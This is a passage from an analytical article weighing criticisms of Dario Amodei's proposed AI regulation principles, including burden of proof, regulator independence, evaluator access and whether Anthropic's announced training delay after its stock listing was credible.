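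The damage this does to the plan depends on who bears the burden of proof. Ambiguous test results favour release if the regulator must show that a model is dangerous, but block it if the developer must show that the model is safe. Amodei's second principle, under which officials could block unacceptable risks, could place the burden on either. The fifth, under which safety should improve as much as capability, fits better with placing it on the developer. A legislator persuaded by Westover and Sheffield could fix much of the problem by writing the developer's burden into law, although this would keep some harmless models off the market.

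Sanders and Casar would ban AI systems that surpass human intellectual abilities instead of judging them case by case. According to Common Dreams, Sanders argues that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. But someone would still have to decide which systems surpass human abilities, and companies would have every reason to argue that theirs did not. The bill's temporary pause would be easier to enforce if it covered all advanced training, since inspectors wouldn't have to judge each model.

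thezvi doubts that the first three principles have enough force. The major labs already test their models, and he expects a company that wanted to could write a risk assessment that satisfied the law and revealed little. He also says labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. METR's November report on Anthropic had the same difficulty, since much of its supporting evidence stayed secret for commercial reasons. A bank can't refuse to show an examiner its books on those grounds, and the same rule for AI labs would probably need a statute.

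### Does it trust officials too much?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a startup that makes AI video tools, thinks the regulator is the plan's single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

"Nothing" is an exaggeration, because Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, and companies could presumably challenge decisions in court. Still, an official who can stop a training run can decide which company leads the industry, which is a much greater power than delaying a product. The Trump administration had already held back models without publishing a standard, and it planned to move senior staff from the testing centre to the White House. A company out of favour with the president would have good reason to fear an agency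 that answered to him.

That is an argument for making the agency independent, with published criteria and a right of appeal. It is also an argument against the status quo, since officials were already restricting models with less process than Amodei proposes.

The plan also relies on officials being able to observe what labs are doing. The New Indian Express compares the speed limit with SALT, the American–Soviet arms agreements that Amodei had used as an example. Satellites could count missiles, but from outside, a data centre training a model's successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. Within the United States, embedded evaluators could solve this by observing the work from inside. Neither side has yet accepted such evaluators from the other, so an international speed limit would be far harder to check.

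### Does it serve a newly listed company?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the essay, after a record $81 billion offering. Its valuation reached about $2 trillion on the first day and later settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, points out that no outsider saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, so nobody can verify the delay. The company's prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in a section on risks to investors. The essay presented much the same fact as an example of responsible leadership. The company also kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

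These are fair reasons to discount the announcement, but they don't show that the delay was fake. A false statement in a prospectus can bring lawsuits, and the blog's author accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. The early disclosure may also protect the delay, because shareholders who bought after reading that safety work could slow progress and reduce revenue will find it harder to complain when it does.

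The share price is weak evidence of motive. It rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, so investors did not appear to punish the company for slowing down. But the company was joining major stock indexes that day, which forces index funds to buy, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the announcement. Investors' response to a six-week delay with products still on sale is also a poor guide to how they would treat a six-month one.

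The more serious complaint is that Anthropic says one thing in essays and another to legislators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy organisation, agreed with much of the essay but noted that Anthropic had promoted only one federal bill, its October draft. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government stop a model only if catastrophe was imminent. In November Amodei asked for nearly the opposite on both points. The company's position could have changed within weeks, but Bullock believes it did not, though he says he would love to be wrong.

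### What a delay leaves to the state

The delays are evidence against the most pessimistic view of voluntary action. Two leading labs gave up weeks of work on their most valuable projects though no law required it, and neither collapsed nor visibly lost its place at the frontier. In February, Karnofsky had expected that a company that paused and warned of danger would look deluded. By autumn, Altman and Amodei were both presenting restraint as a sign of seriousness, and more people were ready to believe them after the Hugging Face attack.

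But the voluntary delays tested only restraint that required little sacrifice. They lasted weeks, while Karnofsky worried about pauses that might last years. Each company chose its own date for resuming, and neither made its rivals slow down. Six weeks after Amodei's September essay, reporters had found few signs that companies were slowing down, according to The Times of Israel.

In its November proposal, OpenAI said it was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A shared measure such as perplexity would help labs compare their models, and embedded evaluators could tell them whether a rival had really paused. Neither would bind a company that chose not to take part. Amodei reached the same conclusion about self-regulation, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone.

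He promised to make legislation based on the five principles one of his "top priorities" as chief executive. As a simple check, Bullock proposed that someone write the strong federal bill the essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it. Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill for the Congress that convenes in January, when Anthropic plans to start training its next model.
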